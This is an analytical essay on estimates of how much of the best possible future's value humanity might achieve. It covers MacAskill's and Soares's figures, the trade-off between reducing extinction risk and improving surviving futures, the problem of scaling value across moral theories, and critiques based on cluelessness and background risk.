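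An average of 6% could result from very different behaviour. If 6% of billionaires give away all their income and the others will never give anything, more wealth won't raise the share given away. But if most people start giving only once they reach some level of wealth, the share could rise towards 100% as more of them reach it. The weak correlation between wealth and giving suggests that few people have such a threshold within the range of wealth seen so far.

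The figures could understate altruism, because some billionaires may plan to give much more later in life or in their wills. They could also overstate it, because some people give to gain status, and some gifts go to causes that do little good. On a linear view, the important quantity is the amount that goes to the best uses, which a total for all giving doesn't measure.

The extrapolation also goes far beyond the wealth anyone has today. A person with a billion dollars is 10,000 times as rich as someone with $100,000, but Forethought expects the people who decide how society goes after advanced AI to be millions or even billions of times richer than we are. Their selfish wants may level off at a level of wealth nobody has reached yet, or new technology may give them more ways to spend money on themselves.

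Forethought takes the figures as weak evidence that even vast wealth won't greatly raise the share spent on altruism, though it still expects some increase. If the share stayed at 6% and a tenth of that went to the best possible uses, those uses would get 0.6% of all resources.

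## Estimates that people have stated

A few people have estimated how much of the best possible future's value humanity might keep. Some estimates come from short calculations and others from one person's overall judgement, and nobody can check them against an outcome. MacAskill has published an estimate and revised it. In 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave probabilities for better and worse futures. People writing online have also calculated or guessed how particular futures compare.

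| Who | Which future | By which moral view | Estimate | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill, 2022 | Average future if humanity survives | The correct view, whatever it is | Under 1% of the best | Overall judgement |
| MacAskill, 2025 | Average future if humanity survives | The correct view, whatever it is | 5–10% of the best | Overall judgement, after studying moral agreement and trade |
| Christiano, 2013 | A successful bargain among people who care about the distant future | His own, roughly linear in happy people | About 10%, probably above 0.1% | Guess |
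| Shulman and Bostrom, 2021 | Humans keep 0.01% of resources and digital minds get the rest | Total utilitarian | About 99.99% | Share of resources |
| Shulman and Bostrom, 2021 | The same division | Ordinary human perspective | Perhaps over 90% | Judgement |
| *Good v. Optimal Futures* | Average future once humanity is safe from extinction | Linear, counting simulated minds | About 1% | An assumed 1% chance of the best path |
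| An online calculation | Ten billion happy people around every reachable star | Total utilitarian | At most one part in 10^15 | Comparison with using all available energy for good experiences |
| Soares, 2022 | Humans never build superintelligent AI | His own values, after reflection | 3% chance of keeping at least 95% | Rough intuition |
| An online essay on alien civilisations | Aliens settle space instead of humans | Expected value, under great uncertainty | 95–99% of what humans would achieve with the same resources | Speculative guess |

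These percentages answer different questions, so ranking them would be a mistake. MacAskill estimates an average, while Soares gives a probability. Christiano's benchmark is the future he would choose based on his own values. If that future were worth only half as much as the best feasible one, his 10% would become 5%. Shulman and Bostrom describe what a deal would be worth if people made it, not how likely people are to make it.

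The definition of survival also affects the estimate, because MacAskill excludes futures whose value is locked in near zero this century. If half of all futures with living humans were like that, counting them would lower his 10% estimate to 5%.

The estimates also aren't independent. *Good v. Optimal Futures* takes its population figures from Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" and from a paper that MacAskill co-wrote, and Bostrom and one other person produced the figures on digital minds. Several estimates assume that value keeps growing with scale and that simulated minds matter morally. If either assumption is wrong, those estimates all fail, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

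### Why MacAskill raised his estimate

In *What We Owe The Future* (2022), MacAskill estimated that the average future in which humanity survives would have less than 1% of the value of the best possible future. According to Forethought, he later raised his estimate closer to 10% because of some of the arguments in *Convergence and Compromise*, then lowered it slightly, to between 5% and 10%, after analysing them in more depth.

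Even if only a narrow range of futures is mostly great, people might aim for one, and trade could help if only some people do. Moorhouse and MacAskill think these possibilities count strongly against an average close to zero.

A little optimism about trade is enough to produce a change of this size. If there is a one-in-ten chance that people with the correct moral view bargain for a future worth 80% of the best possible one, and every other future is worth almost nothing, the average is about 8%. Someone who put that chance at one in a hundred would estimate about 0.8%.

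So the estimate depends heavily on a probability that nobody knows how to measure. MacAskill changed his figure for that probability by roughly a factor of ten because he encountered new arguments, without any new observations of how futures turn out. More arguments could change it by as much again, in either direction.

### Ten billion people around every star

The most extreme ratio in the table is at least 10^15 in favour of a universe optimised for good experiences. It comes from the post that led to the earlier exchange about partly utilitarian AI.

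One commenter objected that the human future in this comparison supports only ten billion people around each star, even though it has the help of a superintelligent AI. The commenter pointed out that forecasters expect about that many people on a single planet without simulated minds or help from superintelligence. A civilisation with far better technology would presumably make other planets habitable and grow much more food. It might also use the whole energy output of each star to run simulated people.

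By a rough calculation, the Sun's output could power about 2 × 10^25 human brains at 20 watts each, about 2 × 10^15 times a population of ten billion. That difference in population is enough to produce the whole ratio. If people with ordinary values used 0.1% of each star's energy to run equally happy minds, the optimised universe would be only 1,000 times better.

A thousandfold loss would still be enormous, and it would be larger if the optimised universe also produced better experiences per unit of energy. But the figure of 10^15 is weak evidence of what human values would lead to, because the author chose the population instead of deriving it from those values.

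The same commenter thought the optimised universe looked so good only by purely utilitarian standards. Many people would dislike a universe of blissful brains without love, friendship or meaningful challenges. Some changes that would make it better by their standards might make it only slightly worse by utilitarian ones. For example, the simulated people could have the option of switching themselves off, which few happy people would use.

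Another reader asked what would follow if the chance of the optimised universe were less than 10^−25. If that universe were 10^15 times as good as the human future, it would then contribute less than a ten-billionth of the expected value of a guaranteed human future. So even when one future is vastly better than another, we can't decide which to work towards without knowing something about their probabilities.

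### Soares's probabilities

Soares considers four possible rulers of the future: humans with a superintelligent AI that does what they would ideally want, humans who never build one, a random alien species, and an AI with aims of its own. He suspects the future's value drops by a large factor at each step down this list. He expects rule by most alien species to be better than an empty universe, though he isn't sure most of them are conscious. He expects that an AI with its own aims would, by default, fill the universe with something worthless.

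He sorted possible futures into seven classes and gave odds for each. For humans who never build superintelligence, he gave two sets. The first includes an 80% chance that aliens, or an AI built by aliens, eventually take over. The second assumes that this never happens. Converted into percentages, the odds are:

| Outcome | Takeover possible | No takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Strong utopia: at least 95% of the potential value | 3% | 14% |
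| Weak utopia: less than that, but at least as good as glorious human civilisations everywhere | 15% | 68% |
| Less than that, but at least as good as filling the universe with fairly happy lives like those of 2022 | 21% | 3% |
| Less than that, but no worse than an empty universe, with a lot of consciousness | 15% | 7% |
| The same, with little or no consciousness | 42% | 7% |
| Worse than an empty universe | 3% | 1% |
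| About as bad as physically possible | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

In the first column, humans stay in control a fifth of the time, but those cases account for about nine tenths of the chance of a utopia of either kind. The odds imply that aliens and their AI systems reach a utopia only about 2% of the time.

Soares gives humans an 82% chance of a utopia if nobody takes over from them. Most of that probability is for a weak utopia, which could be worth anything from just under 95% of the potential value to a tiny fraction of it. Someone could therefore accept all his probabilities and still expect most of the value to be lost.

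The chance of a strong utopia sets a rough minimum for the average. If bad futures don't cancel much of the good, the average is at least 13% without a takeover and at least 2.9% when one is possible. Soares also writes that giving up superintelligence permanently would make the future orders of magnitude worse than using it well. By his own odds, and on the same assumption about bad futures, the average future is at most about 35 times worse than a strong utopia when a takeover is possible, and at most about eight times worse otherwise. He warns that his numbers are off-the-cuff and that he would probably find some of them inconsistent if he thought longer, so they are better evidence of how he ranks these futures than of how much their values differ.

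Soares invited readers to enter their own probabilities. One reader started but gave up, unsure what "value" meant and whose values to use. Someone replied that they should use their own idea of what is good. Readers can answer on that basis, but averaging their answers would mix scales that may have little in common.

Another reader suggested that the results followed from the definitions, because an AI that does what we would ideally want is good by definition and a misaligned one is bad. The reply was that "misaligned" still covers a huge range of outcomes, from close to what we wanted to wildly different. The first definition does favor the aligned AI in the comparison, though. Soares's best case assumes that humans have solved every problem involved in aiming a superintelligence at the right things, so its high value isn't evidence that humans will solve them.

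The essay on alien civilisations seems to contradict Soares. Its guess is that aliens would produce 95–99% as much value as humans from the same resources, mainly because we are massively uncertain about how valuable either civilisation would be, which makes our estimates for the two more alike. But similar estimates don't imply similar results, because if we know of no relevant difference between two civilisations, we should expect the same value from both, even if one will turn out to be a thousand times better. Soares thinks he does know of a difference, which is that human values came from a particular evolutionary history.

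### What the estimates are used for

MacAskill uses his estimates to compare two ways of improving the future. One is to make survival more likely, and the other is to make the future better if we survive. Let *S* be the chance of survival and *F* the average fraction of value if we survive. Removing every risk to survival would add

(1 − *S*) × *F*,

while raising the average future to the level of the best one, without changing the risk, would add

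*S* × (1 − *F*).

MacAskill takes *S* to be 80% and *F* to be 10%, which he says is close to his own views. Removing all risk to survival would then gain 0.02, while raising *F* to 100% would gain 0.72, or 36 times as much. Raising *F* from 10% to 12.5% would be as good as removing all risk to survival.

The ratio changes quickly with the inputs. The first three rows below are MacAskill's, and the others apply the same formula:

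| Chance of survival | Average value if we survive | Ratio of the two gains |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 9,801 |
| 80% | 1% | 396 |
| 80% | 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 10% | 1 |

MacAskill's change of mind between 2022 and 2025 therefore makes a large difference to the ratio. With an 80% chance of survival, the ratio is above 396 if the average is below 1%, and between 36 and 76 if the average is between 5% and 10%.

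In the online discussion *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival*, MacAskill puts the risk of catastrophe at a little below 20%. He says his argument about scale also holds for someone who thinks the risk is much higher, as long as it is below 90%. In the formula, the second gain is larger whenever *S* is greater than *F*, so with an average of 10%, any chance of survival above 10% is enough. He grants that the argument gets a lot weaker as the risk rises. At a 50% risk, for example, the ratio falls from 36 to 9.

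MacAskill adds that people who give some weight to extreme inputs should expect a higher ratio than their median estimate suggests. This is true of the average ratio, but that average can mislead. Suppose the chance of survival is 80% and *F* is equally likely to be 10% or 1%. The ratios are then 36 and 396, which average 216. But the expected gain is 0.011 from removing all the risk and 0.756 from perfecting the future, which is only about 69 times as much. This lower figure is the better one for choosing between the two, because the ratio is highest when removing the risk would gain us least.

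### Whether anyone can close the gap

What to work on depends on both how much room there is for improvement and how far a given effort would move each quantity, because nobody can choose to perfect the future.

With MacAskill's figures, one more percentage point of survival adds 0.001 and one more percentage point of average value adds 0.008. Work to raise average value is therefore better only if each point takes less than eight times as much effort as a point of survival. The break-even ratio is *S*/*F* in general, and it is 50 in the earlier example from *Good v. Optimal Futures*.

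That essay describes steering a safe humanity towards the best path as much harder than making it safe. People could make humanity safer by reducing the risks from AI and engineered diseases, or by improving international cooperation. They might make the best path more likely by spreading altruism or concern for simulated minds, or by building institutions that last long enough to influence later decisions. Whether the second kind of work is fifty times harder is another guess. The essay concludes that the argument may change only the reason for working on existential risk. The reason would be to give the best futures a chance, instead of merely good ones.

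MacAskill calls tractability, meaning how much difference extra work can make, the strongest argument against his position. Because of it, he claims only that improving the future is comparable in priority to ensuring survival, a much weaker conclusion than the ratio of 36 might suggest.

He answers that we should at least try to find out how much can be done. He suggests working to prevent small groups from concentrating power, and giving advanced AI good values that it can reflect on instead of only making it accept correction. He also wants better decisions about how to govern space and what rights digital beings should have. He argues that few people work on these problems because most care far more about catastrophes that could kill them or their families. If so, an additional person might achieve more here than on a problem that many people already work on. But a problem can also be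 neglected because nobody can find a way to make progress on it.

### A vote on where to put the next effort

In March 2025, the Effective Altruism Forum held an event called Existential Choices Debate Week. Tremlett (2025), in *Discussion Thread*, asked the forum's users to vote on the claim that, at the margin, reducing our chance of extinction is better than making the futures in which we survive more valuable. "At the margin" meant where the next talented person or funder without a preference would do the most good. "Our" referred to intelligent life that began on Earth, including digital minds.

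The voters were Forum users who chose to take part, so we can't infer from the vote what people in general think. We also can't infer what fraction of value any voter expected, because someone who expected 1% and thought nothing could raise it might have voted the same way as someone who expected 90%. The reasons people gave are more informative.

Several voters accepted the argument about scale but rejected the conclusion. One thought that making good futures better was probably more important but much less tractable. Another agreed that going from 0% to 1% of the possible value is worth as much as going from 98% to 99%, but thought extinction was one of the very few events whose effects would reliably last. Derek Shiller disagreed with them, arguing that everyone already has reason to worry about extinction, while few people are thinking about how to reach a worthwhile future. Someone replied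 that almost every political movement is trying to improve the future. Shiller answered that these movements mostly assume the world will keep working as it has for the past fifty years, and that far fewer people are planning for a world transformed by AI.

Tremlett favoured work on preventing extinction because he wasn't convinced that other attempts to improve the long-term future would succeed, and because he was uncomfortable with shaping it. He thought that visions that would have seemed fine to him a century ago would probably seem bad today. MacAskill shares this worry about shaping the future. He thinks we should act as if we have almost no idea what the best futures look like, and he proposes aiming for what he calls viatopia, a state of the world from which society can guide itself towards a near-best future. This would avoid committing anyone to a particular vision, but people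 would still have to agree on which conditions make such guidance possible.

Other voters doubted that survival is good at all. One expected the far future to be worse than nothing on average, so reducing the risk of extinction would only make a bad outcome more likely. Others cared mainly about preventing suffering, or saw no value in creating future people for their own sake. They reject the assumptions behind an estimate such as 5–10% of the best possible value, so it isn't a useful starting point for them.

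Some of the disagreement came from the wording. Owen Cotton-Barratt pointed out that an AI that killed every human could still be intelligent life from Earth, so he counted most work on the risks of AI as improving the futures in which "we" survive. William Kiely thought this definition completely changed the ordinary meaning of the question, and ignored it when he voted. So two people could agree that preventing an AI takeover matters most and still vote on opposite sides.

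## The objection that the ratios rest on arbitrary weightings

An estimate such as MacAskill's 5–10% averages over moral views as well as futures, because nobody knows which view is correct. But moral views share no unit of value, so to average them we have to decide how large a gain on one view is compared with a gain on another, and the views themselves provide no basis for deciding. A critic can therefore object that the average depends on an arbitrary choice of scale, and that an equally reasonable choice would have given a very different number.

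The problem arises because we measure value by gambles, and a view's ranking of gambles fixes the ratios between differences in value but not the unit. If we multiply all of a view's values by a thousand, its ranking of every gamble stays the same. For a single view, setting extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1 is therefore harmless. But if we do this for several views and then average them, we assume that the step from extinction to the best feasible future is equally large on all of them.

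### How the same beliefs can give 53% or 0.03%

Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this with three utilitarian views, each with a one-third chance of being correct. One view puts no limit on value in either direction, another limits both goods and bads, and the last limits only goods:

| | Unbounded | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
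| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

The numbers are illustrative. The figure of 0.0001 is generous for an unbounded view, since the earlier calculation for linear views gave about one part in 10^22.

If the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future is the same on all three views, common-sense utopia has an average value of (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3, or about 0.533. A guaranteed common-sense utopia would then be as good as a gamble with a 53% chance of the best feasible future and a 47% chance of extinction.

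We could instead assume that the step from extinction to common-sense utopia is equally large on all three views. If we call that step 1 unit, the best feasible future is worth 10,000 units on the unbounded view and 1.25 units on each of the others. Its average value across the three views is about 3,334 units, so common-sense utopia is worth about 0.03% as much.

The second result is nearly 1,800 times smaller than the first, although nobody has changed their mind about any view or how likely it is. In general, the combined fraction is

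(*p*₁*s*₁*r*₁ + *p*₂*s*₂*r*₂ + *p*₃*s*₃*r*₃) / (*p*₁*s*₁ + *p*₂*s*₂ + *p*₃*s*₃),

where *p* is the probability of each view, *r* is the fraction of value on that view, and *s* is the size of the step from extinction to the best feasible future on the common scale. If we can choose the *s* values freely, we can get any result between 0.0001 and 0.8.

A fraction of value has no unit, so it can be averaged across views without a common scale. Someone with these beliefs can still expect the fraction on the correct view, whatever it is, to be 53% on average, and MacAskill's 5–10% makes sense as this kind of forecast. The choice of scale matters when we use the forecast to compare actions. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of survival and would then get common-sense utopia for certain. Raising the future to the best feasible one gains 3.5 times as much as removing all risk if we give the best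 future the same value on every view, but about 13,300 times as much if we give common-sense utopia the same value on every view.

### The two-envelopes problem

The two-envelope puzzle has the same structure. You hold one of two envelopes, knowing only that one contains twice as much money as the other. The other envelope is equally likely to contain double or half the amount in yours, so it seems to be worth 1.25 times as much on average, and you should switch. But after switching, you could use the same reasoning to switch back. The mistake is to measure both cases in units of your own envelope's contents, which differ between the cases. If the envelopes contain $100 and $200, each is worth $150 on average before you open it, so you have no reason to switch.

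On his website, Reducing Suffering, Tomasik gives a moral version, in which you can help either one human or two elephants. You think there is a 50% chance that all animals count equally, which would make helping the elephants twice as good as helping the human, and a 50% chance that brain size matters and each elephant counts a quarter as much as a human, which would make it half as good. If helping the human is worth 1 unit, helping the elephants is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25 units. But if helping the elephants is worth 1 unit, the same calculation gives 1.25 units for helping the human, so which option looks 25% better depends on which one is used as the unit.

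We can avoid the problem with the envelopes by counting dollars, but moral views have no equivalent unit unless we assume something about what the views have in common. The figures of 53% and 0.03% differ for the same reason, since one calculation uses the best feasible future as its unit and the other uses common-sense utopia.

A common unit may exist when people are uncertain about facts but not about morality. Someone might be sure that only pleasure matters but not know how much pleasure other kinds of minds could feel. She could use the pleasures she knows as her unit. For choices between gambles, this would favour matching at a familiar future, which gives the smaller figure. But someone who doesn't know whether value has a ceiling is uncertain about morality, and learning more about minds wouldn't give her a unit.

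### Rules for matching the scales

In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) look for a principled rule. They start from the proposal that a person uncertain about morality should weight the strength of each view's reasons by the view's probability and choose the option with the highest total.

A seemingly harmless assumption about when two moral views have equal stakes can determine which view settles almost every decision. For example, average and total utilitarianism disagree about whether to halve average wellbeing in order to quadruple the population, which would double total wellbeing. If we assume that the two views have equal stakes in worlds with only one person, total utilitarianism will settle almost every real decision, because its stakes grow with the population. If we assume equal stakes in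 worlds with 10^100 people, average utilitarianism will settle almost all of them. In both cases, this happens even when the other view is much more likely to be correct.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord propose a principle of "equal say", under which views with equal probability should have equal influence on what a person does. One way to achieve this is a range rule, which makes the gap between the best and worst options the same on every view. They reject this rule with an example. Sophie gives 99% probability to a utilitarianism whose best and worst cases are ten billion happy lives and ten billion lives of agony. She gives the remaining 1% to a view on which lying is absolutely wrong and most other things are permissible. A murderer is at her door, and she could save her family by lying. Under the range rule, a lie is as bad on the absolutist view as forcing ten billion people into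 lives of agony is on the utilitarian one, so she should tell the murderer the truth.

They prefer a variance rule, which gives every view's values the same statistical spread. They represent each view as a point in space, with one coordinate for its score on each option. Views that score every option equally have no influence, and they all lie on a single line. Another view's distance from that line can then measure its influence. The ordinary straight-line distance is the standard deviation of the view's scores, so equal influence means equal variance. A separate argument, which treats views as voters and counts how much each gains from a little extra voting power, also leads to the variance rule.

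Both arguments depend on choices that someone could make differently. If distance means the largest difference on any one coordinate, the geometrical argument supports the range rule. If voting power ignores how much a view gains from winning, the other argument leads to a rule based on the average gap between two options. The three philosophers conclude that variance is the best statistical rule, but they don't argue that statistical rules are better than other approaches. They also disagree with each other about whether giving views equal say has any bearing on how the views really compare. They note that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory, so perhaps a view with low stakes should have little influence.

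Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider comparing the views in pairs, using something each pair agrees on. The unbounded view and the view that limits only goods treat bads the same way, so we might assume a given amount of suffering is equally bad on both. Similarly, the two bounded views treat goods the same way, so we might assume the best feasible future is equally good on both. These links put all three views on one scale. If the worst feasible future is as bad on the unbounded view as on the view that limits only goods, the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future is 10,000 times larger on the unbounded view than on the others. Common-sense utopia is then worth about 0.026% of the best feasible future.

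This method can give extreme views enormous power, though it seems less arbitrary than matching statistics because it uses the content of the views. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord imagine someone who is 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism and gives the remaining 0.0001% to a view that forbids lying unless the lie does as much good as saving 10^100 lives. If we make the natural assumption that saving a life is equally good on both views, this person should refuse to lie even to save billions of people, because one millionth of 10^100 is still 10^94.

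### When astronomers revise the size of the universe

Moorhouse and MacAskill object that rules based on the best or worst feasible future depend on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realise that the part of the universe humanity could affect is over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under these rules, someone who learned this would have to give the unbounded view less than a billionth of its previous weight in a choice with effects of known size, such as whether to save one city. Moorhouse and MacAskill find it absurd that discovering more room for value should make the unbounded view irrelevant.

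Matching the views at common-sense utopia has the opposite effect. The unbounded view keeps its weight in choices about one city, and its weight in choices about the whole universe grows a billionfold. This seems more reasonable, since more is at stake on that view when the universe is larger, but it also moves back towards letting extreme views dominate, which equal say was meant to prevent.

The variance rule can avoid the problem if it bases the spread on a person's fundamental prior, meaning the probabilities she would assign before seeing any evidence, because learning about galaxies doesn't change these. But Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord accept that for some philosophers of probability, such a prior is just a fact about a person's psychology. If so, two people who agree about every moral view and every fact about galaxies could still get different ratios.

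A fundamental prior might also give the unbounded view very little influence. MacAskill grants that, before knowing what the world is like, someone with an unbounded view would want it to have most of its influence in worlds where far more value is possible than in ours, perhaps an infinite amount. The view would then have little influence in our world, and the combined value of common-sense utopia would move towards the 0.8 that the bounded views give it. This weakens his and Moorhouse's conclusion that the fairest ways of combining views are fussy because the unbounded view has the most at stake in choices between good futures. They offer that conclusion tentatively and call comparisons between theories "very thorny".

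### A safe option and an ambitious one

The choice of rule can also change what someone ought to do. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare two options:

| | Best feasible future | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Worst feasible future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe option | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| Ambitious option | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

On the unbounded view, the safe option is worth 0.05 and the ambitious one 0.6. On the view that limits both goods and bads, the safe option is worth 0.77 and the ambitious one 0.6. On the view that limits only goods, the safe option is still worth 0.77, but the ambitious one is worth about −999, because a 10% chance of the worst future outweighs everything else.

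Combining these with the earlier numbers gives the following results, where the best feasible future is always worth 1:

| What is equal on all three views | Common-sense utopia | Safe option | Ambitious option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step from extinction to best | 0.53 | 0.53 | −333 |
| Step from worst to best | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Step from worst to extinction | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Variance, if the four futures are equally likely | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
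| Step from extinction to common-sense utopia | 0.0003 | 0.05 | 0.48 |
| Nothing overall, but views compared in pairs | 0.0003 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

The safe option is vastly better under the first rule and worse under the others. Moorhouse and MacAskill's variance calculation, using their own numerical assumptions, makes the safe option only slightly better. The variance result is sensitive to the prior. If the prior gives the worst future zero probability and the other three equal probabilities, the ambitious option becomes far worse than extinction.

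Most of this instability comes from the chance of the worst future rather than from disagreement about common-sense utopia. If the ambitious option had a 30% chance of extinction and no chance of anything worse, it would be worth 0.7 on every view and would be the better option under every rule in the table, even though the value of common-sense utopia can vary by a factor of nearly 2,000.

### Which future counts as the best feasible one

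Even within one moral view, the fraction of value a future keeps depends on which future is at the 99.99th percentile. This matters when value is a product of factors or has a heavy tail, but also in the simplest linear case. Suppose that humanity will either settle every reachable galaxy or never leave the Milky Way, and that it will make perfect use of whatever it settles. If the chance of settling everything is 1 in 5,000, the best feasible future includes all 20 billion galaxies. If the chance is 1 in 20,000, the best feasible future includes only one. Moving from the first probability to the second raises the value of common-sense utopia, relative to the best feasible future, from about one part in 10^22 to about one part in 10^11.

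The definition avoids some of the arbitrariness by using the probabilities of a very well-informed observer, but nobody today knows what those probabilities would be. Comparisons between two ordinary futures are less open to the objection. On a linear view, for example, two well-used galaxies are worth twice as much as one, whichever future is at the top of the scale.

### Extra weight for scenarios with more at stake

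People sometimes give a scenario more weight than its probability because more is at stake in it. Forethought argues that we should act mainly as if humans, AI systems and aliens would broadly converge on the same values under good conditions, even though it may be just as likely that almost nobody would.

Forethought supports this with a calculation. Suppose that nobody's values converge, that you have a billionth of all power, and that the future is on track to be worth a hundred-millionth of what it would be worth to you if you had all the power. By seeking power throughout your life, you might gain a hundred times as much influence and raise the future's value to a millionth. If values do converge, the chance of survival might be 80% and the average value of surviving futures 10%. You could then achieve the same gain by raising the chance of survival by one part in 100,000, and Forethought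 thinks a lifetime of work could do more than that.

But this calculation needs a common unit too. It assumes that the future you would create with absolute power if values don't converge matters exactly as much as the best feasible future if they do. If the first future mattered ten times as much as the second, doing as well would require making survival one part in 10,000 more likely. MacAskill, however, thinks less is at stake if values don't converge, because he expects to care strongly about what happens on a cosmic scale mainly if they do. Forethought calls this reason "much more debatable" than the calculation.

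The same question arises for one defence of Dichotomy in *Beyond Existential Risk*, which is that less is at stake if moral realism is false. Someone might consider realism 50% likely, and expect surviving futures to be worth 0.2 on average if it is true and 0.02 if it is false. The combined average is 0.11 if the stakes are equal, but almost 0.2 if a hundred times as much is at stake under realism.

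In the online discussion of Dichotomy, a reader objects that quasi-realists would reject the extra weight given to moral realism. Quasi-realists think that moral claims express attitudes rather than describe independent facts, but that we can still properly call them true. A quasi-realist who cares about poor people can say that she ought to help them, and that this would be so even if her attitudes were different. For her, discovering that realism is false wouldn't make poverty any less important. The objection shows that the stakes needn't be lower without realism, but not that they are the same. Anyone who wants to give realism extra weight needs a separate argument for how much.

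### The weight of suffering against happiness

In the earlier example of threats, one group used half of all resources well while others used 1% to do harm. That future was worth 0.49 if harm and good weighed the same, but −0.5 if harm weighed 100 times as much.

Someone who thinks 1 and 100 are equally likely to be the correct weight for suffering might want to average them, but as in the elephant problem, there are two ways to do this. If happiness has the same value on both views, the average badness of suffering is 50.5 units, and the future is slightly worse than extinction. If suffering has the same badness on both views, happiness is worth either 1 unit or 0.01, with an average of 0.505. Suffering then counts only about twice as much as happiness, and the future is worth 0.48.

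People's own choices, such as how much happiness they would want in return for an hour of severe pain, could narrow the range of reasonable weights. But those choices wouldn't show whether one being's happiness can make up for another's suffering, and many people who give suffering extra weight do so because they think it can't.

### Denying that moral views can be compared

Some philosophers go further and deny that there is a correct match. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord cite several who think moral theories can never be compared. John Broome thinks they almost never can be. In *Climate Matters* (2012), he argues that different theories value a change in population in their own units and that "most theories of value will be incomparable in this way". He concludes that expected value can rarely help someone who is uncertain about value itself.

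If Broome is right, there is no correct combined figure for common-sense utopia, so neither 53% nor 0.03% is correct. A statistical rule could still be useful as a fair procedure, just as a vote can be fair without measuring how much each voter cares. But its result would be a compromise between views, not an estimate of how good the future is.

Tarsney takes a middle position in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, granting that the general methods of comparison all seem to have fatal flaws but arguing that some classes of theories share principles strong enough to make them comparable. The three utilitarian views in the example all add up the same happiness and suffering, and disagree mainly about ceilings. A view on which worshipping the right god matters most may share nothing with them that could provide a common unit. So accepting the pairwise figure for the utilitarian views doesn't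 justify assuming that a similar figure exists for all moral views together.

These doubts don't affect most ratios within a single view. A linear utilitarian needs only her own unit to compare common-sense utopia with a perfectly used universe. But some people find certain futures incomparable even within one view, and for them the ratios between those futures may not exist.

### Doubts about astronomical value

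Other critics think we know too little about the far future to say even whether it would be good. *Axiological Cluelessness* (Kruus 2025, preprint) distinguishes two degrees of ignorance. Strong cluelessness means our evidence about the far future's value is perfectly balanced between good and bad. Weak cluelessness means only that we are ignorant enough to need to adjust our calculations.

Kruus uses the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that the course of history depends heavily on what people discover, and that nobody can know a discovery in advance, because knowing it would mean it had already been made. Kruus also cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research on political and economic experts, which found that the accuracy of their forecasts fell towards chance about five years ahead. Estimates of the value of humanity's future often cover between 100 million and 10 billion years.

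If strong cluelessness is correct, the average value of surviving futures is zero, because for every good future there is an equally likely bad one that cancels it. Preventing extinction would then gain nothing on average, and Kruus finds that certain global health charities would do more good per dollar. An average of zero would leave more room for improving the future, but we probably wouldn't know how to do it, since someone who can't tell whether the far future will be good will also struggle to tell which actions would improve it.

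The evidence supports weak cluelessness much better than strong cluelessness. We can't predict what medical researchers will discover in the next fifty years, but we can expect their discoveries to help patients more often than harm them, because most of them are trying to help. If future people try to make their lives good more often than they try to make them bad, the evidence isn't perfectly balanced. Still, this shows only that the average is probably above zero, and it could be a very small fraction.

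The philosopher David Thorstad doubts the astronomical figures for a different reason. He argues that people who calculate the value of reducing existential risk often neglect background risk, the danger that remains at other times, as well as how populations will really change. If humanity faces the same risk *r* in every century, and every century it survives is worth *v*, the expected value of the future is

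*v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

With a 20% risk per century, the expected value of the future is 4*v*, where *v* is the value of one century. Removing all risk from the present century raises it to 5*v*, a gain of one century's worth of value. With a 1% risk, the expected value rises from 99*v* to 100*v*, so the gain is the same. The gain can be astronomical only if the risk later falls to almost nothing and stays there, or if later centuries are vastly more valuable than this one.

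Constant risk would also change the best feasible future. With a 20% risk per century, humanity would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of lasting another 41 centuries, which is too little time to reach other galaxies. The average future would last 4 centuries, or about a tenth as long. A common-sense utopia that lasted 41 centuries might then be close to the best feasible future, even on a linear view.

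But this holds only if we are almost certain that the risk will stay high. If there is more than a 1 in 10,000 chance that humanity becomes permanently safe and fills the reachable universe well, that future is the benchmark again. Moderate doubt about whether such a future is possible therefore makes the fractions of value smaller, because most surviving futures fall far short of it. They would be larger only if we were almost certain that no such future is possible.

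### Which ratios survive

A combined fraction always lies between the lowest and highest fractions on the separate views, whichever rule we use, so it is safer to report that range. For common-sense utopia in the example, the range is 0.0001 to 0.8, which is too wide to be of much use. But if the fractions were 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the future would count as mostly great under every rule, and the choice of rule would hardly matter.

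The claim that most surviving futures fall far short of the best is strongest when it doesn't rely on averaging across moral views. If Moorhouse and MacAskill are right to reject easygoing views, every remaining view either gives common-sense utopia a small fraction of the best future's value or makes a mostly-great future depend on removing almost every bad. The claim then holds on each view separately, so it doesn't matter how their scales are matched. But if an easygoing view has even a 10% chance of being correct, some rule for matching scales will let it dominate the average. The case for pessimism therefore depends much more on the arguments against easygoing views than on any average.

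Some comparisons between actions also hold whichever rule is used. As explained earlier, perfecting the future gains more than removing all risk whenever the chance of survival is greater than the fraction of value. With a 90% chance of survival and common-sense utopia as the result, perfecting the future gains 2.25 times as much as removing all risk on the bounded views and about 90,000 times as much on the unbounded one, so it is the better action under every rule. With a 70% chance of survival, it still gains more on the unbounded view but gains less on the bounded ones, so the better action depends on the rule. MacAskill's ratio of 36 is therefore not robust to the choice of rule, even in cases where every rule gives the same better action.

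For simplicity, this example assumes that the best feasible future is the same on every view. The best future usually differs between views, so no single effort could perfect the future by every standard.

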